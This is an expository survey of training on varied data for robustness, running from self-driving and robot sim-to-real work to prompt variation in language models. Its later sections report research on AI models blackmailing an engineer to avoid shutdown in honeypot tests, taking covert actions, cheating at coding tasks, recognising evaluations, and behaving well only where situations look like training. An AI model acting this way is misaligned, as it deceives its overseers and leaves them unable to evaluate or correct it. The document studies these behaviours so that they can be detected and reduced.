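Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at NVIDIA to steer from a single front camera. Dean Pomerleau's 1989 system, ALVINN, inspired them by showing that a trained network could steer a car on public roads. They warn that if the network learned only from human driving, the car would slowly drift off the road. They therefore mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, so that the left and right ones recorded what the centre camera would see if the car were off-centre.

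Software produced further shifts and rotations by transforming the image from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and trees. Each altered view was labelled with steering that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds. The sizes of the shifts and rotations came from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation measured in human drivers. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, also describes pairing shifted views with steering back to the lane centre.

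A small calculation shows what these examples do. Suppose the road is straight and a slight steering bias pushes the car 5 cm to the right every second. Let $y_n$ be its distance in metres from the lane centre after $n$ seconds. A network trained only on centred views might steer straight wherever it is, in which case

$$y_{n+1} = y_n + 0.05 .$$

If the network's steering also gets worse as the view becomes less familiar, adding 20% of the current offset each second, then $y_{n+1} = 1.2\,y_n + 0.05$. A network trained with recovery examples aims to remove the offset in two seconds, so it removes about half of the current offset each second, giving $y_{n+1} = 0.5\,y_n + 0.05$.

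| Time | No recovery examples, steers straight | No recovery examples, steering gets worse | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 5 seconds | 0.25 m | 0.37 m | 0.10 m |
| 9 seconds | 0.45 m | 1.04 m | 0.10 m |
| 20 seconds | 1.00 m | – | 0.10 m |

In NVIDIA's simulator, a human takes over when the car is more than a metre off-centre. The first network reaches that distance in about 20 seconds and the second in nine, while the third settles 10 cm from the centre. All three make the same error when the car is centred, so testing them on recordings of good human driving could not distinguish them.

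Recovery examples also cover a limited range. If the third network's examples stop at half a metre and the network steers straight beyond that, a gust that pushes the car to 0.6 m leaves it drifting again, and the car reaches one metre eight seconds later.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA's car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without intervention. Bojarski and colleagues did not report results for a network trained without the shifted views, so their results do not show how much the views contributed. The perturbations supplied examples of unusual positions in the lane, while the examples of fog, snow, rain and night driving came from the 72 hours of real recordings.

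### Randomising a simulator

A simulator can vary much more than the camera position, and it can calculate the correct answer for every scene it generates. Domain randomisation chooses the simulator's settings at random during training. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes this from data augmentation, which can alter only the finished image. Moving a lamp in a simulator also moves the shadows, which brightening a photograph does not do.

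Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, put forward the hypothesis behind the method. If the simulator varies enough, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal version. An image $o(x,e)$ depends on relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture. Training minimises the loss $l$ averaged over both:

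$$\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\,l(o(x,e),y)\,\big].$$

If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, this encourages the network to ignore $e$. But the average covers only the values of $e$ that the developer samples. The hypothesis therefore requires that training could have produced the situations that occur in use, which is much the same condition as in Calian and colleagues' theorem about image distortions.

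Tobin and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. For each training image they sampled:

- up to 10 distracting objects, and the positions of everything on the table
- a texture for every surface, chosen from plain colours, gradients and checker patterns
- the number, position and direction of the lights
- the camera's position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, its angle within 0.1 radians and its field of view within 5%
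- the type and amount of image noise.

The scenes looked nothing like a real laboratory, but the researchers centred the box of possible camera positions on a viewpoint they had matched by hand to the real camera. The ranges were therefore based on some knowledge of the deployment conditions.

On 480 real images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Removing distracting objects from training, while still varying texture, lighting and viewpoint, raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but raised the error for an object on its own only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Removing image noise made almost no difference, while performance fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures.

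Sadeghi and Levine (2016) had earlier applied the same approach to flight in *CAD2RL*. They trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture, then flew it in two university buildings. It collided about once every 27 metres in one building and once every 14 metres in the other, which had narrower corridors and stronger air currents. A simpler controller, trained only to predict whether the next metre was clear, collided about twice as often.

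The drone also handled some structures it had not seen in training, such as a staircase, which it climbed until it reached a safety height limit. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The simulator's wall textures included glass, but no training scene had contained a reflective door. Reflection was not among the properties varied in training, and varying the others more widely would not have added it.

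Sadeghi and Levine also compared simulators on a simpler task, finding free space in 620 real images, and found that variety mattered more than realism. A network trained on randomised hallways did better than one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings.

### Letting the ranges widen

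Someone still has to choose the ranges. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the physical system, so that random variation around it will cover reality. OpenAI's earlier work on a robot hand had also needed a lot of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the real robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges. For the network that controls the hand, the procedure works as follows:

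1. Start each parameter at a single value calibrated against the real robot, so that there is only one training environment.
2. Pick a parameter at random and fix it at the top or bottom of its range, while sampling the others from within theirs.
3. Run the network there and record how well it does.
4. When enough results have accumulated for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

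For example, if friction varies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the hand does well at 1.1 while the other parameters vary randomly, the upper limit might rise to 1.15. Between these checks, the network trains on environments drawn from all the current ranges. The method measures total variety by the average logarithm of the range widths. The parameters include gravity, object sizes, motor delays and sensor noise. A separate vision network trains on varied lighting, materials and camera positions.

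A network can ignore the colour of a table, but it can't ignore friction, because a slippery cube has to be turned differently from a sticky one. Akkaya and colleagues therefore gave the control network a memory. They report clear signs that the network adjusts to its environment while handling the cube, rather than using one behaviour everywhere.

After training equivalent to about 13,000 years of experience, the network controlled a real hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Standard software worked out the sequence of moves, and the network carried them out. Vision was harder to transfer. The team used a cube with built-in sensors while the vision network could not yet estimate how far each face had turned, and again in some later experiments. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

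The simulator still had to be accurate, even with wider ranges. The simulated fingers moved visibly differently from the real ones, so Akkaya and colleagues added tendons and pulleys to the model and recalibrated it, which improved performance significantly. The procedure can widen the variation only in parameters that someone has already built into the simulator. To try to cover some of the physical effects they had not modelled, they also added disturbances generated by random neural networks.

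### Synthetic weather for steering

A model's performance can also guide the choice of perturbations for recorded images. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained NVIDIA's steering network on nine "basis perturbations": blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness channels. They hoped combinations of these would approximate more complex conditions, such as snow or frost, which might resemble a mixture of water drops, blur and whitening.

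A blur of a given width and a given change in brightness have no common scale, so Shen and colleagues measured each one by its effect. For ten candidate settings $p$ of a perturbation, they calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the altered and original images, and the steering accuracy (MA) of a network trained on the originals. They then kept five settings, including the mildest and the most severe, by making the smallest gap between neighbours as large as possible:

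$$\max_{p_1<\dots<p_5}\;\min_i\;\big(|\mathrm{MA}(p_{i+1})-\mathrm{MA}(p_i)| + \alpha\,|\mathrm{FID}(p_{i+1})-\mathrm{FID}(p_i)|\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The chosen settings are closer together where accuracy changes faster. Brightness changes harmed steering most, while blur and noise harmed it least.

In each round of training, the method finds the level of each of nine perturbations at which the current network does worst, and adds images perturbed at those levels to the originals. A final stage uses only clean images. The test covers the nine perturbations separately, all nine combined, and seven that were absent from training: snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the network trained on clean images. Accuracy is the share of steering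 predictions within a set angle of the human's, averaged over six angles from 1.5 to 75 degrees.

| Training method | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perturbed images at once | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Worst level of each perturbation | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| The same, with frequency information | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

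In the last row, the network also receives a version of the image broken down into coarse and fine patterns. On unseen perturbations, choosing the worst levels gains only about one point over using all the perturbed images, while the extra input gains almost five. So most of the method's advantage on unseen conditions comes from changing the network and its input. The variety of perturbations also matters. With brightness as the only basis perturbation, the gain on unseen conditions was 1.6 points, compared with 13.8 for all nine.

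The full method scored 88.4% on single perturbations, 82.9% on unseen ones and 74.6% on combinations. Combinations of familiar perturbations were harder than unseen perturbations, partly because some of the unseen ones were easy. Pixelation, for example, barely affected even the original network. In synthetic snow, average accuracy rose from 56% to 81%, but in synthetic fog it rose only from 53% to 66%, and in the thickest fog from 48% to 56%. One reason may be that the basis perturbations cannot make fog thicker with distance.

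Shen and colleagues found gains on four sets of real driving recordings, with the average gain ranging from about 7 points on a small Honda set to 33 on an Audi set. Their headline improvement of up to 77% on unseen perturbations is the largest gain in any one test. All these tests compare predictions with a human's steering one image at a time, so they do not show whether the car would stay in its lane. In real fog, a steering error would also move the car and change the next camera image.

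### Robots that see, read and act

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that separately changes seven aspects of simulated table-top tasks, giving 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol allows models to train only on the standard demonstrations, with none of the variants available before testing.

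Results differ greatly between kinds of change. One version of the OpenVLA-OFT model succeeded 97.6% of the time in the original setting, but only 21.7% on the benchmark when the arm started in a different pose. Fei and colleagues then trained it further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose reached only 30.3%. A new starting pose changes the movements the robot must make as well as the camera image, which may be why it was harder to fix. Fei and colleagues describe the test variations as unseen, but the training scenes came from the same automated pipeline, so many of the tests were probably new examples of familiar changes.

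The table compares this model's success rates, in per cent, with those of MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). MCF-Proto expresses movements relative to what the robot currently sees.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT, standard training | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
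| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 58.4 |

ΔWAM almost solves the starting-pose problem without any varied training, but it has the lowest score for layout. Even in the newest models, robustness to one change is weak evidence of robustness to another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its model lost less than two points under new lighting, backgrounds or sensor noise, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

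*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* tests whether simple image augmentation can help when such a model improves by trial and error. In this kind of training, an actor chooses the movements and a critic estimates how well things will turn out. The actor uses these estimates to learn which movements to repeat. The study gave the critic two kinds of altered images. An overlay blends the camera image equally with a random photograph, and a shift moves the image by up to 10 pixels. The table shows two models' average success across five visual changes from LIBERO-Plus.

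| Training | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 56.7% | 27.0% |
| Trial and error, no augmentation | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Overlays for the critic | 81.7% | 66.0% |
| Shifts for the critic | 78.9% | 76.0% |
| Overlays and shifts for the critic | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Overlays for the actor and critic | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Trial and error alone brought larger gains than augmentation did. Which augmentation worked better depended on the model's weakness. $\pi_{0.5}$ performed worst with sensor noise, where overlays raised its success rate from 40.7% to 67.8%. GR00T N1.5 performed worst with a moved camera, where shifts raised its success rate from 39.4% to 58.8%.

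Using both together was worse than using the better one alone, perhaps because the combination altered the images too much. This seems to conflict with Mintun and colleagues' finding that unhelpful distortions do little harm if helpful ones are also present. But their training mixtures contained some images with only the helpful distortion, whereas here every altered image had both. Applying one or the other at random would be a fairer comparison.

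When the actor received altered images, it could not do the task at all. The study's explanation is that the actor then produces too many bad actions, so the training algorithm discards too much of each update. When only the critic receives altered images, the actor benefits solely through the critic's better estimates. A perturbation that leaves the correct label unchanged can therefore still ruin training if it is applied to the wrong component. The study ran each setting only once, and all in simulation, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

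Real conditions often change together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair. If poor light alone preserved 80% of a robot's normal success rate and a moved camera alone preserved 60%, independent effects would leave 48% when both occurred. The measured results were consistently worse than independence predicts. Testing lighting and camera position separately would overestimate how well the robot performs when both change.

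They also found that separate tests can make a model look better than it is, because it can pass some of them while ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did almost as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry on with the original task. Rewording doesn't reveal this problem because the correct behaviour stays the same, whereas changing the requested object requires the robot to act differently.

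## Language models trained on and tested with varied prompts

The size of a text edit is a poor guide to how much the correct response should change. Deleting "not" from a contract can reverse an obligation, while translating the contract into French replaces almost every word but should leave the obligation unchanged.

Developers can perturb a prompt, the text a language model receives, by rewording it, changing its format, swapping names or numbers, translating it, or adding context such as a remark from the user. Rewording should usually leave the answer unchanged. Changing a number in an arithmetic question changes the answer, but the developer can calculate the correct answer to the new question. Changing a name should not affect how the model responds, but sometimes it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in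 a fictional scenario that gave it an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved badly much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Around 2020, researchers developed two kinds of test that address this problem. To make a contrast set, a person slightly edits existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changes, for instance by making a favourable film review unfavourable. A behavioural checklist names abilities such as handling negation and tests each with many short examples. Some of these tests edit the input in ways that shouldn't change the output, and others in ways that should change it in a known direction. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a model can pass the first kind of test by ignoring the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT sometimes did.

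### Varying the instructions

Fine-tuning means training a general model further on examples of a particular task. Developers often put the same instruction in front of every example, and the model can come to depend on the instruction's exact wording. In one example from *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025), adding the word "Question" to a prompt raised accuracy from 66.9% to 86.3%.

Wei and colleagues' remedy, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, keeps the questions and answers the same but switches to another randomly chosen instruction every few training steps. They had ten language models write the instructions, then used 400 for training and 50 others for testing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The table gives averages over five tests.

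| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the 50 new prompts | Standard deviation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt chosen by an automatic search | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| 400 varied prompts | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

(The last row uses the same training settings for all five tests. The paper's main table mixes settings.)

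About ten good prompts were enough to get strong results in most cases. But the 50 test prompts came from the same ten models as the training prompts, so this is a near shift if distance is measured by how the prompts were produced. The test prompts are also likely to share habits of phrasing, which makes them less informative than 50 independent prompts. Wei and colleagues did not test prompts typed by ordinary users.

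In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether varied wording also helps with harder problems. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, learned to solve puzzles with one box on a 6×6 grid, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of new such puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4.

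The model could still solve the puzzles. Lin and colleagues showed this with a test that deliberately asked for numbers but accepted only the original words, and the model solved 93% of it. The model had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training. They then trained it with four random words as the commands in each example, and separately with examples that included worked reasoning.

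| Training examples | Original puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97–100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |

(The ranges cover three sets of new commands. Lin and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best average on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat flattering.)

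Varying the commands almost completely fixed the problem with renamed commands, but on its own it made performance on harder puzzles slightly worse. A card game gave a similar result. The model had to combine four cards to make 24, and the standard training counted every picture card as 10. Training with other values, such as 7, 8 and 9, raised accuracy from 23% to 71% when picture cards counted as 5, but only from 7% to 9% when they counted as 12. Numbers above 10 were unfamiliar to the model. Training on examples with worked reasoning, without varying the card values, raised accuracy with 12s to 85%. Those examples came from a newer model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the task, so that model's skill, as well as the format, may have contributed to the gain.

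### How many instructions are enough?

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, studied how many different instructions a model must be trained on before it can follow new ones. They trained small language models to replace one string of letters with another. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The training set always had a million examples, so adding rules meant fewer examples of each.

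Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, even though they had seen each training rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on over 1,000 rules succeeded. When some rules did not apply to the string and the model had to leave it unchanged, about 400 rules were enough.

The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with heavily patterned strings, such as "aaabbbccc", and tested them on rules with less repetition. Models trained on one highly constrained pattern failed. Mixing patterns helped only when there were enough rules, and 500 rules were too few. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of instructions for the same kind of office task may fail on other kinds of tasks.

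These thresholds come from tiny models trained on one artificial task, so they do not show how many instructions a current model needs. Newer work does also find a benefit from variety. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on either varied or similar worked solutions from the same pool, then gave both versions identical reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On problem types absent from the fine-tuning, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the version trained on varied solutions. However, the reinforcement learning had included those types, so they were not new to either version when tested.

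### Training a model to ignore a remark

Language models often agree with a user's mistaken belief, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and keep its answer. Then they add a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer. The developer does not have to write any target answers.

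A second version of the method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the activations at word position $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$, and let $\theta_0$ be the original weights. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|^2,$$

where the wrapped prompt includes the remark and the clean prompt does not. The average covers only the text after the remark, which is the same in both prompts.

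Irpan and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions and tested them on a fourth, MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
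| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The test questions were new, but the remark suggested a wrong answer, as it had in training. The model became only partly invariant even to this familiar kind of perturbation. When Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the wrapped prompt, the model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time. Training it to produce those activations itself gave less than half the improvement that copying them did.

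The source of the target answers also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% on ordinary MMLU questions before training and 89.1% after training on its own answers. Training on answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, cut its score to 66.4%.

Consistency training assumes that the model's original answer was good, so it can make a model consistently wrong. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. For example, a user who says "I think it's B, because the diagram is mislabelled" has given information that should affect the answer. Rewording can get models to comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Consistency training reduced these failures, though it sometimes made models refuse more harmless requests.

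### Training close to the test

Developers want safety training to produce good behaviour even in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, carries over to new situations. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. After training on a narrow set of scenarios, the models took covert actions less often in a wider set of test scenarios, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested.

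That confound could be large. Suppose a model takes a covert action in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test, and in none when it does. If training raises its recognition of tests from 0% to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though the model behaves as badly as before whenever it does not recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues checked for this effect by adding or removing reasoning about being tested in the models' written chain of thought. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed the rate of covert actions, so recognising the test did affect behaviour.

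Kutasov and colleagues compared training on scenarios similar to a test with training on less similar material. Their tests were honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. In one, an AI agent about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. The table shows the average rate of harmful choices across three honeypots for versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Tokens are words or parts of words.

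| Additional training | Amount of data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

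Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation had only a modest effect, and adding good reasons to the examples had a much larger effect. The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 of the tokens, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

The advice data has a clearer advantage on a more distant test, Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which puts a model through a broader range of situations than the honeypots. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures of this kind. They consider training on honeypots risky because it removes a warning sign of misalignment without removing much of the misalignment itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released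 model whose training included such honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

The advice data is far from the honeypots in format but closer in subject, since in both someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The quality of the responses also mattered more than the choice of scenarios. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the model trained on the advice data still made harmful choices 19% of the time, close to the original 22%.

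Other training material was further from the test in both format and subject. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, most of them unrelated to blackmail, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also tried a method much closer to ordinary augmentation, in which they kept harmful user requests unchanged but varied the background instructions and added descriptions of software tools the model didn't need. Reinforcement learning on these altered prompts reduced harmful choices in the honeypots slightly faster than on the originals.

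### Training on traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at OpenAI. They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training without them.

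The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while three got significantly worse. For another model, the 5% contained only health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these, whose subject is far from health, gives the model impossible coding tasks and tests whether it cheats. The score on that evaluation rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

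The varied conversations alone did not produce these gains. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of the ten representative evaluations, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness, none improved significantly. Like the rewriting step at Anthropic, this suggests that varied scenarios help little unless the training signal also captures what good behaviour in them consists of.

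The trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. The extra refusals do not explain the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may be less distant than they look. A test of whether a model cheats at coding and a medical conversation that calls for admitting uncertainty could both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. The researchers hope this is so, because training a few such tendencies could then improve behaviour in many situations. Their evidence is an average rank correlation of 0.107 between scores on different alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models, which is weak but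 higher than chance would produce.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles the prompt contains, so that developers can add new ones later. The trained models followed unfamiliar principles better than models that were only given the principles in their instructions. This was also true in finance and medicine, which the training did not cover.

### Models that recognise tests

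All these results come from tests, and models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the activations of six open models. They recorded each model's activations on 16 pairs of short prompts, where one prompt was written to indicate a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction in activation space, then measured how well it separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

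The AUROC at every model's best layer was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Real chats also differ from benchmark questions in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of it. The internal measure did not predict which responses would mention it, and in most of the models it correlated with what they wrote no more strongly than a random direction did.

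A model's output can therefore be a poor guide to what it can detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards, with a detection rate of 45.5% compared with 12.5%. The paper also reports that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

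More realistic tests may not solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks worth testing for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses AI models for. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect it is being tested from the task alone, however convincing the details are.

A model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment without doing so strategically. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fragile model, which has overfitted to incidental features that tests share, from a strategic one, which uses those features to pursue different objectives in different settings. The fragile model's overfitting is an ordinary failure of generalisation, like that of a steering network trained only in daylight. The two models behave identically within the evaluation, so more results from the same kind of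 test cannot distinguish them.

To make testing more like real use, Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 evaluations on real conversations with OpenAI's products, processed to protect privacy. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so its gains extend beyond artificial prompts. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model's ability to recognise tests could explain part of that difference, and so could the different subjects of the two groups. Past conversations also contain few of the rare, high-stakes decisions that cause the most concern.

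### Should safety training include the decisions that matter most?

Developers have mostly trained models on chats and limited tasks, and relied on good behaviour carrying over to more consequential decisions. Some researchers want to train on those decisions directly. They would include scenarios about whether to evade human control, how to use unexpected power, and whether to revise the goals a developer has set, each in many different settings. This is like adding the two-tined wooden fork to the training set instead of hoping the network will recognise it. It need not change much of the training, since Jagadeesh and colleagues changed only 5%.

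One objection is that nobody knows which features of the prompts to vary. An image's brightness can be adjusted along a scale, but ethical situations have no obvious scale, and they differ in so many ways that even a large set of scenarios will cover them sparsely. The model could also learn a narrower distinction than the developer intended. For example, a model rewarded for honesty might learn to be honest only when somebody can check.

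Supporters can answer that developers can try a change and measure its effect on a held-out test, without first identifying every dimension that matters. Anthropic found one useful dimension by noticing that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without software tools, while the failures appeared when the model was acting as an agent with tools. This method finds dimensions that matter for the held-out test, so it depends on that test resembling deployment in the relevant ways.

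Another objection is that invented scenarios about seizing power look like tests. Training on them may teach a model how to behave in tests and make the tests less informative. The advice data partly avoids this problem, because a conversation about a copyright dispute looks like ordinary use. Its success shows that a developer can improve behaviour in honeypots without training on them. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured that success with honeypots and automated audits, which a model might also recognise as tests.

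The most difficult objection is that a model may learn where the training distribution ends. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a situation seems like training and otherwise follows some other tendency. Training on a new scenario could then widen the range of situations that seem like training, leaving the other tendency unchanged. Developers would see the model behave well in each added scenario and conclude that the method was working. The result would resemble the ReLU function that is flat near the data and steep beyond it, except that the flat region would grow with every round of training. Even a small cue might let the model recognise that it is outside training. For example, a programming task that uses a library released last week cannot have come from last year's training data.

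One reply is to keep training on recent conversations from deployment. This narrows the gap but cannot close it, because live conversations are always newer than the latest training data. Another is that current models do not seem to limit good behaviour to situations like their training, since the model trained only on health conversations also improved at coding tasks. That argument assumes models sort situations by subject. If they sort them by whether they look like a test, the model could have treated the health conversations and coding tasks as the same kind of situation.

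Editing a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether its knowledge of evaluations affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested.

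## How coverage of conditions is measured

A developer who cannot test everything needs to know how much a test suite leaves out. Coverage measures this, but the result depends on what the developer counts, so the same suite can score 100% on one measure and 1% on another. The developer might count entries on a written list, combinations of those entries, regions of a feature space, or neurons inside the model.

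### Listed conditions

The simplest measure is the share of listed conditions that appear in at least one test. Suppose the developer of the car camera lists ten conditions, each either present or absent: darkness, rain, fog, snow, low sun, a wet road, a tunnel, worn lane markings, roadworks and a dirty lens. Two tests cover every condition in both states, one with all ten absent and one with all ten present. The suite scores 100%, although the second scene is impossible and a failure on it would not show which condition caused it.

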